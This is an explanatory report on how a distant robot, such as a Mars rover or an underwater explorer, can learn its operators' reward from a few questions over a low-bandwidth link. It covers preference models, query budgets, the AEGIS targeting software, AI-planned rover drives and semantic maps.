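# Learning a robot's reward from few questions over a narrow communication link

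## What is the problem of learning a reward over a narrow link?

In reward learning over a narrow link, a robot has to find out what its operators want while its connection to them carries only a few questions. Suppose a planetary rover photographs a rock unlike any in its records. The scientists on Earth may want more pictures of it, or they may want the rover to drive on to the site they already chose, and the rover can't tell which from the picture. It can send the picture to Earth and wait for an answer, but the link has room for only a few such messages, so asking about this rock leaves one fewer for later discoveries.

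In this report, the operator is the person or science team whose wishes the robot should serve and who answers its questions. A query is one such question together with the data needed to answer it, and the query budget is the number of queries a mission allows.

The rover lacks the operator's reward function, a rule that gives each state or course of action a number according to how much the operator wants it. Planning software needs such a rule because it scores possible courses of action and selects the one with the highest score. The rover carries only an estimate of the operator's reward function, called its reward model, and queries are a way to improve that estimate.

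### Why engineers cannot simply write the reward down

Engineers usually write the reward by hand and correct it after watching what goes wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports how the reward functions in eight publications on self-driving software were designed. According to their designers, all eight began as a weighted sum, whose weights or terms they then adjusted by trial and error until the software drove acceptably.

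Trial and error gets harder as the number of conditions grows. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, describe designers who change a reward to correct the robot's behaviour in one environment and find that the change has broken it in another. They distinguish the true reward, which the designer knows only implicitly, from the proxy reward, which the designer puts into numbers. A proxy is misspecified when a robot that follows it behaves in ways that score badly on the true reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write that this usually happens in new scenarios, when a reward designed with certain training situations in mind leads to unintended behaviour in a different one. Their example is a new type of terrain, which is what a rover is sent to explore.

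In exploration, scientists may also be unable to state what interests them. *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) assumes this for camera-carrying robots, since a robot could compute the interest function on board if the operator could express it as a formula. The operator also cannot train a complete model beforehand, because nobody has a representative set of pictures from a place that nobody has studied. Earlier systems avoided the difficulty in one of two ways. AEGIS and OASIS, which let robots pick out scientifically relevant images and follow them up, rely on a model of relevance that engineers supply in advance. "Curious" robots move towards anything that their vision software flags as surprising, and scientists have no direct way to tell them which surprises matter.

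An engineer can stop a misbehaving robot on Earth, change a weight and run it again, but the operator of a distant robot cannot. Vandi Verma, who drives rovers for NASA, explains that the team does not steer in real time because a signal takes minutes to arrive. Instead, the team sends commands for a whole Martian day and sees the images after the drive. By then the rover has already driven past a rock or spent the day on it. "We cannot go and correct a mistake we might have made," another driver, Sean McGill, told The Spokesman-Review. Software has begun to do some of the planning. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the Perseverance rover made two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, along waypoints produced by vision-language models. As software makes more of the day's choices, it matters more how well it represents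 what the operators want.

### Ratner's proposal

This form of the problem goes back to a fellowship proposal by Ellis Ratner of the University of California, Berkeley, the first author of the 2018 paper on reward design. NASA lists the project as "Robot Learning and Autonomy with Reduced Supervision Through Active Reward Design". Ratner's award was in the 2018 class of NASA's Space Technology Research Fellowships, which go to graduate students, according to UCSB's *Congratulations Jeff* (2018), a notice about another winner.

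Ratner starts from the problem that a badly designed, or misspecified, reward can lead a robot to harm itself or the astronauts around it. Ratner proposes active reward design, in which the robot asks people about the desired reward when it needs to. They might reply with a demonstration, a correction, a preference between two behaviours, or a complete reward function.

The proposal names two settings for the experiments. In the first, Astrobee works close to people inside the International Space Station. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory describes it as a free-flying robot about the size of a volleyball that moves on ducted fans. In the second, a rover such as K-REX works on a distant planet, where the operator can supervise it only a little and it has to learn from a limited number of queries. Ratner gives bandwidth, the rate at which the link carries data, as an example of what would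 set that limit.

An astronaut in the same module can answer at once, and the main worry is what the robot does before it asks. The rover, by contrast, can ask only a few questions. The proposal is a single paragraph of plans that poses the problem but gives no rule for choosing queries and no results. Jamieson and colleagues came to much the same problem from oceanography, where robots communicate by sound through water, and they call bandwidth perhaps the biggest bottleneck to exploring remote places.

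### The basic model

Most methods for learning a reward from answers build on one small model. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives a standard version. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, for instance one day's drive. A list of numbers called features, φ, describes each trajectory: how far the rover went, how many pictures it took of what. The reward of a trajectory A is a weighted sum of its features,

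R(A) = w·φ(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + …

The robot can compute the features, but it does not know the weights w, which encode what the operator cares about. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible set of weights.

Now the operator compares two trajectories, A and B, and picks one. People sometimes pick the option that is worse by their own lights, above all when the two are close, so the model makes the choice a matter of probability:

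P(operator picks A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

When the two rewards are equal the choice is a coin toss, and as the gap grows the better option becomes nearly certain. The number β sets how reliable the operator is. This is the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, whose 1952 paper on paired comparisons the recent literature still cites (*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) is one instance). Bayes' rule then turns the answer into new probabilities, the posterior:

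P(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × P(w)

The robot multiplies in one factor for each answer in a series. This assumes that each answer depends only on the weights and the query being answered, and that the weights do not change between answers.

In an invented example, the rover can stay at the rock for part of the day, taking 20 pictures and driving 100 metres, or drive on, taking no pictures and covering 200 metres. Measuring pictures in tens and distance in hundreds of metres gives features (2, 1) for staying and (0, 2) for driving on. The two candidate rewards are "rock", under which the scientists value both pictures and distance, with weights (1.5, 1), and "route", under which they value only distance, with weights (0, 1). The rover's initial probabilities are 25% for "rock" and 75% for "route", and β is 1.

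| Candidate | Reward of staying | Reward of driving on | Chance that the operator picks staying | Prior | Posterior if the operator picks staying | Posterior if the operator picks driving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock (1.5, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Route (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

The first posterior comes from 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.22 for "rock" and 0.75 × 0.27 = 0.20 for "route", each divided by their sum.

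The rover can choose the plan with the highest expected reward. For a linear reward, this is the same as planning with the average of the weights, as Ratner and colleagues do. Before the operator answers, staying has an expected reward of 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 and driving on has 2, so the rover leaves. If the operator picks staying, the expected reward of staying rises to about 2.6 and the rover remains at the rock. The answer changes the rover's plan even though it leaves the rover less certain about the reward, at nearly even odds.

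Such an answer carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık notes, while a photograph sent with the question uses far more of the link's capacity. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that the update also works with other forms of question, such as those answered by rankings or corrections, provided there is a model of how likely each response is under each reward.

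Two assumptions in the linear model are questionable. The first is that the necessary features exist. An unfamiliar rock may correspond to none of the quantities that engineers programmed in, and then there is no weight to learn. Jamieson and colleagues have the robot group what it sees into kinds of things, describe each image by the kinds it contains, and learn the reward from this short semantic representation. The second assumption is that more of a desirable feature is always better. In Bıyık's mini-golf task, a robot with a linear reward tried only shots near the edges of the area it could reach, because the best shot under a linear reward always lies near a corner. A team that wants five pictures of the rock but has no use for fifty needs a feature that expresses this preference.

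### Two measures of success

Researchers can judge a learned reward by how close it is to the true reward, or by how much true reward the robot earns when it acts on the learned one.

Bıyık measures closeness by alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and weights drawn from the robot's posterior, averaged over many draws. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It doesn't depend on the length of the weights, which is appropriate because doubling every weight doesn't change how the plans rank. Only an experimenter who has set the true weights can compute alignment, so it is used mainly in simulation.

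To evaluate behaviour, the experimenter scores the robot's chosen plan with the true reward. Regret is how far this score falls below that of the best available plan. Ratner and colleagues, for instance, measured regret on 100 grid worlds that differed from the ones their participants had designed rewards for.

Suppose "rock" is the true reward. Before the answer, the rover's alignment is 0.67, and it drives on, earning 2 when it could have earned 4. After the answer, its alignment is 0.79 and it stays, so its regret is zero. More queries could raise its alignment to 1, but the rover would earn no more on this choice, because it stays under any weights with 2w₁ greater than w₂.

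The two measures usually differ in this way. Ellis and colleagues observe that many weights can produce the same reward and many rewards the same behaviour, so effort spent on learning every weight precisely may be wasted. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) has a case study in which successive kinds of feedback shrink the set of possible weights. After a final comparison, a small set remains, all of which lead to equally good trajectories in all four environments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of equivalent rewards, those that put all policies (rules for acting) in the same order and those that only have the same best policies.

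Closeness to the true weights can still matter when the task changes. Weights of (0.6, 1) also keep the rover at the rock today. Suppose that tomorrow, taking 20 pictures means giving up 200 metres of driving. Under the true weights the pictures are still worth more, 3 against 2, but under (0.6, 1) the driving is worth more, 2 against 1.2, so the rover drives on. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the general point that a person's behaviour in a single task always fits infinitely many rewards. A learner that has narrowed these down to rewards with the same best policies in every task can use any of them in a new task and still act optimally.

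A reward model can also fit the operator's answers and still produce terrible behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a small example in which a state with reward −1 leads to a state with reward M. The paper assumes that the comparisons give a state credit for what it leads to. The learned reward then makes the −1 state attractive in itself, and a robot that maximises the learned reward averages a true reward of −1 per step. In one version of the example, where M = 10 and the robot has an even chance at each step of getting from the starting state to the −1 state, the best policy averages 2.25.

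The operator ultimately cares about the robot's behaviour, but behaviour is an imperfect test of a reward model. Ellis and colleagues note that a robot with a good reward model may still earn little reward because its planner is poor.

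## How many questions can a distant robot ask?

Five things limit how many questions a distant robot can ask its operators and how many rounds it can ask them in: the data rate of the link, the delay, the contact windows (periods in which robot and operator can exchange data), the robot's energy, and the operators' time. In each round, the robot sends one or more questions and gets the answers before it asks anything else. A robot that can ask thirty questions can use each answer to choose the next question if it has thirty rounds, but it has to choose them all in advance if it has only one.

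### The five limits on Mars

NASA has two working rovers on Mars, Curiosity and Perseverance, and neither sends much data straight to Earth. The direct link carries 500 to 32,000 bits per second, according to the trade site All About Circuits. At those rates, a compressed photograph of 800,000 bits takes between 25 seconds and 27 minutes. The rovers send nearly everything to orbiters, which relay it to Earth. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs both rovers, says 99.9% of Perseverance's science data goes this way. A rover can send data to an orbiter at up to 2 million bits per second, according to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*. At that top rate, the same photograph takes 0.4 seconds.

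The delay depends on the distance between Earth and Mars. A signal takes about 3 minutes to cross at the closest approach and 22.4 minutes at the farthest, so the fastest possible reply takes between 6 and 45 minutes. Mars also turns the rover away from Earth for about 12 hours a day. If light time were the only limit, the remaining hours would allow 16 exchanges a day at the greatest distance and more than a hundred at the smallest.

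Contact windows reduce this much further. An orbiter can receive a rover's data only while it is overhead, typically for 8 to 12 minutes according to SpaceNexus' *Interplanetary Internet*, a space-industry blog. On a typical day, the relay network uses two to four passes by Europe's Trace Gas Orbiter, one to three by the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and at most one by Mars Odyssey. From February to May 2026, these three together carried about 3,190 million bits a day, according to NASA's figures. For the two rovers combined, that averages 37 kbit/s (thousand bits per second) over 24 hours, a small fraction of the peak rate. A fourth orbiter, MAVEN, lost contact in December 2025, but the others have since carried slightly more than all four used to.

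Commands have a narrower window because they usually go directly from Earth. NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language* explains that the team must reserve time on a large Deep Space Network antenna, which has to point at Mars just when Perseverance wakes up and turns its own antenna towards Earth. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024) report in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance* that the team nominally sends commands once per sol, or Martian day, because of the long light times and the planet's rotation. Light time alone would allow many more exchanges, so most of the restriction must come from the rotation and from how people and antennas work.

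Each query uses energy for a picture, some processing and radio time, energy the robot could otherwise use for driving and measuring. Jamieson and colleagues treat this energy use as negligible in their model of an underwater explorer and let the robot ask while it does other things. This assumption is more plausible when a picture takes under a second to send than when the transmitter has to run for minutes.

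The operators' time is also scarce. Mars Daily's *NASA software unlocks Martian rover productivity* (2021) describes dozens of people starting each Perseverance planning session with a lot of new data and limited time to go through it. Questions from the rover would add to that work.

### A dive and a day on Mars

For any period, such as a dive or a day, the number of queries can be no larger than the smallest of three quantities:

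queries ≤ min( s·r·T / b, H / a, E / e )

Here, r is the data rate, T is the total contact time, s is the share of the link that queries may use, and b is the number of bits per query. H is the time operators have for answering, and a is the time per answer. E is the energy available for queries, and e is the energy per query. Delay and contact windows separately determine the number of rounds.

An underwater robot with an acoustic link of 1 kbit/s could send 36 photographs as queries during an eight-hour dive, since a photograph of 800,000 bits takes 800 seconds to send and the dive lasts 28,800 seconds. The rate is assumed for easy arithmetic, and a modem's actual rate varies with distance, depth and noise. The estimate of 36 is optimistic because the robot also needs the link to report its position and condition, and the answer to the last photograph would come when the dive is over. If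 queries get half the link, the robot can send 18 photographs. With the whole link, it could send three at 100 bits per second or 360 at 10 kbit/s.

The link's data rate limits this robot far more than anything else, provided its battery can power the transmitter throughout. Sound travels about 1.5 kilometres per second in seawater, so a message from a depth of three kilometres takes two seconds each way. The reply can be a single "interesting" or "not interesting". An operator who needs a minute to judge each photograph then waits twelve minutes for the next, and the robot can receive each answer before it chooses another picture. Halving the data in each query would double the number of questions the robot can ask.

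Whether 36 queries are enough depends on what the robot has to learn. Jamieson and colleagues cite earlier work in which robots learned people's ratings or preferences from about 10 to 100 queries, but say a reward model for natural images can need hundreds, even when the robot chooses its queries well.

A rover with two ten-minute relay passes a day at 1 Mbit/s can send 600 million bits per pass. That is enough for 750 photographs of the same size, or 1,500 a day. But the rover gets only two rounds of questions and answers a day, and only if the team answers everything from one pass before the next. At a minute per photograph, 1,500 answers would take 25 hours of work every day. If the team can spare one hour a day, the rover gets 60 answers and uses 4% of the link's capacity.

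Real Mars operations are more lopsided. In early 2026 the three orbiters carried enough data each day for about 4,000 such photographs, or 2,000 for each rover if they shared it equally, but commands go up only once per sol.

| | Dive (assumed) | Mars day (assumed) | Mars day (2026 relay volume, one uplink) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs the link could carry | 36 | 1,500 | about 2,000 |
| Answers the operators could give, at one minute each | 480, if someone attends throughout | 60, in one hour | 60, in one hour |
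| Rounds | up to 36 | 2 | at most 1 |
| Resulting budget | 36 queries, one at a time | 60 queries in two sets | 60 queries in one set |

The minute per answer and the hour per day are guesses, and a real team might argue over one photograph for much longer. Queries would also have to share the relay volume with the rovers' science data. Even a tenth of that volume would carry 200 photographs a day, more than three times as many as the operators could answer in their hour.

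### Why a rover gets less than one round a day

The rover teams' working routine explains the last column. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) describes this routine in Curiosity's fourth year. The rover drives and moves its arm during the Martian day, then sends its state and data through one or two relay passes late in the day. The team on Earth checks the rover's condition and what it accomplished, decides on the next activities, turns them into commands, verifies them and sends them the following Martian morning. When the schedule works, the data arrive in the morning on Earth and the team plans while the rover sleeps.

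The team often can't send the rover a new plan every sol, because a sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day. To keep to the rover's schedule, people would have to start work 40 minutes later each day, and within about a month their shifts would have moved through every hour of the day and night. This schedule exhausted the teams, and missions kept to it only for the first three months. Since then, the team has worked during the day on Earth. In many weeks, the rover's data therefore arrive at night, the rover wakes up before anyone has written a new plan, and the finished commands wait until its next morning.

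The planners call the sols in between "restricted sols" and avoid driving on them, because after a drive they would have to plan the next sol without having seen where the rover stopped. Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017), in *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*, count 41% of Curiosity's sols as restricted. Weekends and holidays have a similar effect, since the team then writes one plan for several sols. Jamieson, Todd and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Efficiently to Enable Human-Multi-Robot Collaboration in Space Exploration*, say that a full cycle can take up to three sols.

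More relay passes don't necessarily let a rover ask more questions. Curiosity's planners call a pass "decisional" if its data reach them before the next planning shift begins. In Gaines and colleagues' example sol, the rover had several relay passes, but only one was decisional. If the rover photographs an odd rock after that pass, later passes can't deliver its question in time for the shift, so the planners can't consider it for another cycle.

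Counting plans gives a better estimate of the number of rounds than counting passes. In Curiosity's 19-sol survey of the Pahrump Hills outcrop, the planning team worked nine shifts. Seven fell in a restricted period, largely through luck of timing, according to the case study. In a later campaign, Perseverance's team prepared 48 plans for a drive of 2.44 kilometres over 83 sols. A rover that sent questions with every decisional pass would have had at most nine rounds in the first campaign and 48 in the second, or about one every two sols in each case.

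A few days ahead, a separate group of planners gives the daily team a skeleton plan with guidelines on how much energy, time and data each sol may use. To make room for these queries, the planners would have to reserve some of each, along with an hour of the scientists' attention. Neither description of Curiosity's operations includes such an allowance.

### What laser links would change

A much faster link to Earth is technically possible. In a NASA test in December 2023, a laser terminal on Psyche, a spacecraft on its way to an asteroid, sent video from 31 million kilometres away at 267 Mbit/s. At that rate, all 750 photographs from the example would take about two seconds to send. Mars is always farther away than that, and a laser signal weakens with distance. However, NASA reports that it still exchanged signals with Psyche at about 350 million kilometres on the experiment's 65th and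 final pass, on 2 September 2025.

This demonstration has ended, and the orbiters that serve Curiosity and Perseverance still send their data to radio antennas on Earth. IEEE Photonics Society's *IEEE Study Presents Operational Results from NASA's Deep Space Optical Communications Project* describes lasers as a possible complement to radio on future missions.

A laser link would do little for reward learning on Mars, because bandwidth barely limits it. Laser light travels no faster than radio waves, and the team would still send commands once per sol, so the rover could not ask questions more often. It could attach more data to each question, such as a panorama instead of a single photograph, which might help scientists answer well. A probe that now has only a slow direct link would gain much more.

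### Choosing targets without asking

Mars teams can already use the hours when nobody can answer a rover. After a drive, a rover often has daylight and power left at a place no one on Earth has seen. The AEGIS software lets it choose rocks there by criteria that scientists set beforehand. Estlin and colleagues described the version for the Opportunity rover in 2012. Jamieson and colleagues cite it as an example of "opportunistic science", in which the robot applies simple tests to decide whether to switch on another instrument.

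*Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) explains how the Curiosity rover chooses targets for its laser. The rover takes a picture with its navigation camera. An algorithm called Rockster finds sharp edges in the picture and joins them into closed outlines, which become the candidate targets. The software computes properties of each candidate, such as brightness, shape and distance. It discards targets that are too small or out of range, and ranks the rest by how closely they match ideal values set by the science team. The rover then fires its laser at the top-ranked target, vaporises a speck of rock and determines its composition from the light given off. Choosing the target takes between two and a half and seven and a half minutes on the rover's 133 MHz processor, according to JPL.

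*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that, on 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, AEGIS picked the material the scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, against about 24% expected without intelligent targeting. Over Curiosity's first four years with the software, the rate stayed above 86%, against less than 20% for blind pointing. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance. In Perseverance's 83-sol drive, AEGIS chose 56 of the 112 rocks that the laser measured, and people chose the rest. The team usually includes AEGIS in any plan with a drive, unless energy is very short.

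But the 93% measures how well the software finds what the scientists have already described. In reward-learning terms, the ideal values are a handwritten reward function, which AEGIS maximises but never revises. Perseverance's default settings favour pale outcrops, because bedrock is usually lighter than the loose soil around it. Francis and colleagues report that where there is no outcrop and the loose rocks are few, small and dark, the software sometimes picks a patch of pale soil. This is a mild case of the misspecified proxy from *Inverse Reward Design*, since brightness doesn't indicate bedrock on that terrain. The error does little harm here because the team wants some soil measurements anyway.

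People do the learning instead. The team can change the settings with every set of commands, though in practice it keeps one robust profile for long periods. AEGIS's measurements sometimes arrive in time to influence the next day's plan. In one case, they showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the Perseverance team wanted, so the team drove on without spending time on a sample. The scientists learned more about what is worth measuring that day, but they did not change the rover's settings.

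Jamieson and colleagues point out that AEGIS and OASIS also don't predict what lies in places the robot hasn't seen, so they can change the robot's path only to move it closer to something it has already detected. A robot that learns a reward for kinds of terrain could use that reward to decide where to go next.

### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

Generative AI has also been used to plan a rover's route. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two such drives, on 8 and 10 December 2025. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, analysed pictures from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples and laid out a continuous path with waypoints, which is normally the rover drivers' job. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of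 the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

All of this took place on Earth. JPL used Claude, and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives more details. The engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving. When they reviewed its route, they made only minor changes. Ground-level images, which the model had not received, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route there more finely. The engineers estimate that the method will halve route-planning time, but they made this forecast after two drives, and Anthropic reported it in describing its own product.

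If the forecast holds, operators would have more time, which is the scarce resource on Mars missions. Drivers could use the hours they save on waypoints for more drives, as Anthropic suggests, or for answering a rover's questions, which could allow a larger query budget. The number of rounds would stay the same unless faster planning also let the team catch an earlier uplink.

The engineers decided what counted as a good route and the model looked for one, so neither account describes reward learning. The drivers' change to the route at the corridor was a correction, one of the forms of feedback in Ratner's proposal. A reward learner would treat it as evidence of how the drivers weigh a cautious path against a simple one, and would plan the next corridor accordingly. JPL and Anthropic report the change only as part of the review.

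## What kind of question says most for the data sent?

On the eight-hour dive in the last section, the robot could ask only 36 questions because each one included an 800,000-bit photograph. Each reply took only one bit. The robot could ask far more questions if the operator needed to see less to answer each one.

### A photograph against a shared list

Suppose the robot and operator hold the same numbered list of 30,000 trajectories. Each number fits into 15 bits, so the robot can ask "17,204 or 8,311?" in 30 bits, and the operator can answer in one. The robot could ask more than 26,000 such questions with the data needed to send one photograph, not counting the addresses and error checks that real messages also carry.

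Nobody has to send the list itself. In *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes*, Flamich and Gündüz (2026) explain the principle with an old method of secret writing, in which two people who own the same edition of a book exchange messages by sending only the positions of letters in its text. Two computers can produce such a "book" by running the same random-number generator from the same starting value. Robot paths suit this method because software often assembles them from a few standard moves. The simulated explorer of Jamieson and colleagues strings together five moves, each chosen from 13 straight lines. This gives 371,293 possible paths, so 19 bits are enough to identify any of them.

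The size of a reply limits how much the robot can learn from it. A reply chosen from k possible answers carries at most log₂ k bits. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats every form of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which differs from one form to another. A label is a choice between two words, while a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the robot could have followed. The table applies this to the list of 30,000 and assumes that, for the correction, the operator replaces the robot's plan with one of the 100 trajectories most like it.

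| Form of question | Data to the operator | Data back | Most the answer can carry | The operator's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on one photograph | 800,000 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | Look at one picture and judge it |
| Comparison of two trajectories | 30 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | Imagine two outcomes and weigh them |
| Best of eight trajectories | 120 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | Weigh eight outcomes |
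| Ranking of eight trajectories | 120 bits | 16 bits | 15.3 bits | Put all eight in order |
| Correction of a plan | 15 bits | 7 bits | 6.6 bits | Find the fault and choose a better plan |
| Demonstration | None | 15 bits | 14.9 bits | Plan the whole trajectory |

Every row except the first assumes that the operator already knows the place well enough to imagine what each trajectory would bring.

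Real answers usually carry less information than the ceiling because people make mistakes and the robot can partly predict the reply. For example, before the rover asks whether to stay at the rock or drive on, its initial probabilities of 25% and 75% give it 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the reward. The answer reduces this to 0.59 bits on average, so the information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty, is 0.22 bits.

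### Getting more from the same data

Once the robot has sent images to the operator, how much it can learn from them depends on what it asks. Sending eight photographs takes 6.4 million bits. If the operator picks the best one, the answer carries at most 3 bits. A yes or no for each photograph carries up to 8 bits, and a full ranking up to 15.3. However, a ranking gives only the order, so eight dull photographs and eight fascinating ones can produce the same answer, while yes-or-no labels would distinguish them.

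The same applies to trajectories. An operator who chooses the best of eight returns at most 3 bits, but if the robot arranges the same eight in four pairs, the operator can return 4 bits by choosing the better one in each pair.

Bıyık also describes scale questions, in which the person moves a slider between two trajectories to show how strongly they prefer one. Sending the operator a question with an eleven-position slider takes no more data than sending a plain comparison, and the answer can carry up to 3.5 bits. For example, if the operator makes no errors, a plain choice of A over B rules out the weights under which B is better, leaving all those on the other side of a boundary. A slider position between the two ends gives an equation that the weights must satisfy, which leaves only a thin slice of the possible weights.

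Jamieson and colleagues use only yes-or-no labels and name other kinds of reward as a next step. That step would add little data on an acoustic link, since a five-point rating makes the reply two bits longer and leaves the photograph the same size.

### What the operator can answer easily

In the table, demonstrations give the most information for the data sent, with no data going to the operator and almost 15 bits coming back. Bıyık gives reasons to distrust that figure. Learning from demonstrations depends on people showing the robot nearly the best behaviour, which they rarely do because steering a robot from a distance is hard, some robots have many joints to control at once, and people have cognitive limits. Comparisons are easier to give, but each one provides little information.

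Several researchers therefore combine demonstrations with comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) presents one such method, DemPref. In simulation, it needed fewer questions than a standard method that used comparisons alone. In a user study, people rated the robot trained with DemPref as more successful than one trained by a standard method from demonstrations, and they preferred using DemPref.

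*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) explains that demonstrations should come first because they give coarse information about the whole reward, and comparisons can then settle single aspects of it. The paper proves that if the robot picks its comparisons by information gain, this order yields at least as much information as any other. The algorithm in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* picks, at each step, the type of feedback with the highest expected information gain. In a small test with three reward weights, it also chose demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards.

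Choosing questions by information gain also spares the operator some effort. Information gain is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the operator's expected uncertainty, so it is high when the robot cannot predict the answer but the operator can give it easily.

A Mars team produces something like a demonstration every time it writes a plan, without sending extra data or spending extra time. A rover could learn from those plans, but it would need to account for why the team made them. On restricted sols, for example, the planners avoid driving because of their own work schedule. A rover that treated every plan as evidence of the reward would wrongly infer that its operators sometimes consider distance undesirable.

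There is little evidence on how tiring each form is. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, screened 199 publications on robots that learn from people and found 20 that measured effects on both the robot and the person. Five of these assessed mental workload, typically with a NASA questionnaire, and half of the 20 tested fewer than 25 people. The review describes preferences and ratings as simple formats that people can give through a screen, while demonstrations need more elaborate equipment and processing. This supports the rough order of effort in the table, but the review doesn't report minutes per answer, which a mission planner could use.

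Coroiu and colleagues also ran a virtual reality experiment in which people judged how a robot moved around them. Some gave feedback when the system asked for it, and others whenever they wished. The unprompted feedback matched people's own sense of safety better. An operator on Earth could also give unprompted feedback, but only about what the robot has already sent, whereas the people in the experiment could see the robot throughout.

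### Why a shared list is not enough

A number stands for a path across the seabed, and the operator has to know what lies along it. Without a map, the operator can't tell whether "17,204" crosses a reef or bare sand. With a map of the seabed's shape, the operator can follow the path but may still not know that it passes an animal nobody has described. Only the robot has seen the animal, so the operator's choice between two numbers can't convey whether it is worth a visit.

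Jamieson and colleagues conclude from this that a robot in an unknown environment can make only one type of query, in which it sends an image and receives a label. The operator also doesn't know enough about the surroundings to recommend a course of action, which rules out demonstrations and corrections too.

The restriction is looser when the operator and the robot already share some knowledge. Questions about a trade-off between familiar quantities, such as 100 metres of driving against ten more pictures, need no image. On Mars, the team also has pictures from orbit and data on slopes, and can judge many routes from those. Comparisons that need little data are therefore most practical on Mars, where the link has room to spare. They are harder to use with the underwater robot, which needs them far more, because it works in places that people know much less well.

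### Maps made of labels

An underwater robot can send the operator a map instead of assuming that the operator already has one. A semantic map records a category number for each spot, such as the number for sand or a type of coral, rather than what the spot looks like. *Streaming Scene Maps for Co-Robotic Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Girdhar, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that builds such maps during a dive and lets users adjust how much data the maps take.

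The robot starts without any categories. Its software extracts small visual features from each camera image and works out where each one lies in space. It divides the surroundings into cells and assigns every feature to a category using a Chinese restaurant process, a statistical rule named after customers who tend to join crowded tables. A feature joins an existing category with probability proportional to n + α, where n is the number of features of that category in the cell and the cells next to it. It starts a new category with probability proportional to γ.

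Suppose α is 0.1 and γ is 0.001, and a cell and its neighbours contain eight features of category 1 and two of category 2. Before the software uses the next feature's appearance, category 1 has a probability of 79%, category 2 has 21%, and a new category has about one in 10,000. Neighbouring cells therefore tend to get the same category, and the number of categories can grow as the robot observes new things. A third setting, β, controls how narrow a range of features each category covers.

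Each cell then takes its most common category. The software drops the cells' height to get a flat image in which each pixel is a category number, and compresses it losslessly as a PNG. Large uniform areas compress well, so maps with fewer and bigger patches need less data. Users control this through α, β and γ.

The three settings also determine whether the categories are useful. Different settings can make the software separate the parts of a coral, the species, or whole colonies of species that grow together. To match the scientists' interests, Girdhar and colleagues propose testing combinations of settings on expert-annotated pictures from a similar place, and choosing the combination whose categories share the most information with the annotations. The annotations determine only these three numbers. The software still learns the categories on the spot, so it can handle places unlike any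 in the annotated pictures.

Girdhar and colleagues tested 36 combinations in simulated missions over a 10-by-10-metre area of real coral reef and recorded the size of each compressed map in bytes. They also measured how much information each map shared with the original photographs and with an expert's map of coral species. In a tank with artificial seaweed, stones, sand and a crab, a small underwater vehicle mapped the different surfaces well despite noisy position estimates. The researchers call these experiments preliminary. The only transmission rate they state is their acoustic modem's peak of about 10 kbit/s over one kilometre.

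Suppose a map divides the reef into 100 by 100 cells and labels each cell with one of seven categories or "not visited". Each cell then takes 3 bits, and the whole map takes 30,000 bits before compression. At 1 kbit/s, the robot sends the map in 30 seconds, while a single photograph takes over 13 minutes. Kaeli, Singh and Leonard, who also worked on maps for slow acoustic links, put the usual throughput at only tens of bytes per second. At 50 bytes per second, the map takes 75 seconds and the photograph 33 minutes.

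### Can an operator judge from a map?

Girdhar and colleagues want the scientist to look at the map and assign a value to each category, which the robot then uses to plan its path. One short message would then replace many queries. But a year later Jamieson and colleagues, a group that includes Girdhar, object that operators cannot tell from a semantic representation whether an image interests them. For example, a biologist who has never seen an image from "category 5" would not know what the label means.

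The two papers are closer than this suggests. The 2019 system already lets the operator request typical pictures of a category to learn what it stands for, and assigning values was still only planned. Both approaches need photographs, and the map shows which ones are worth sending.

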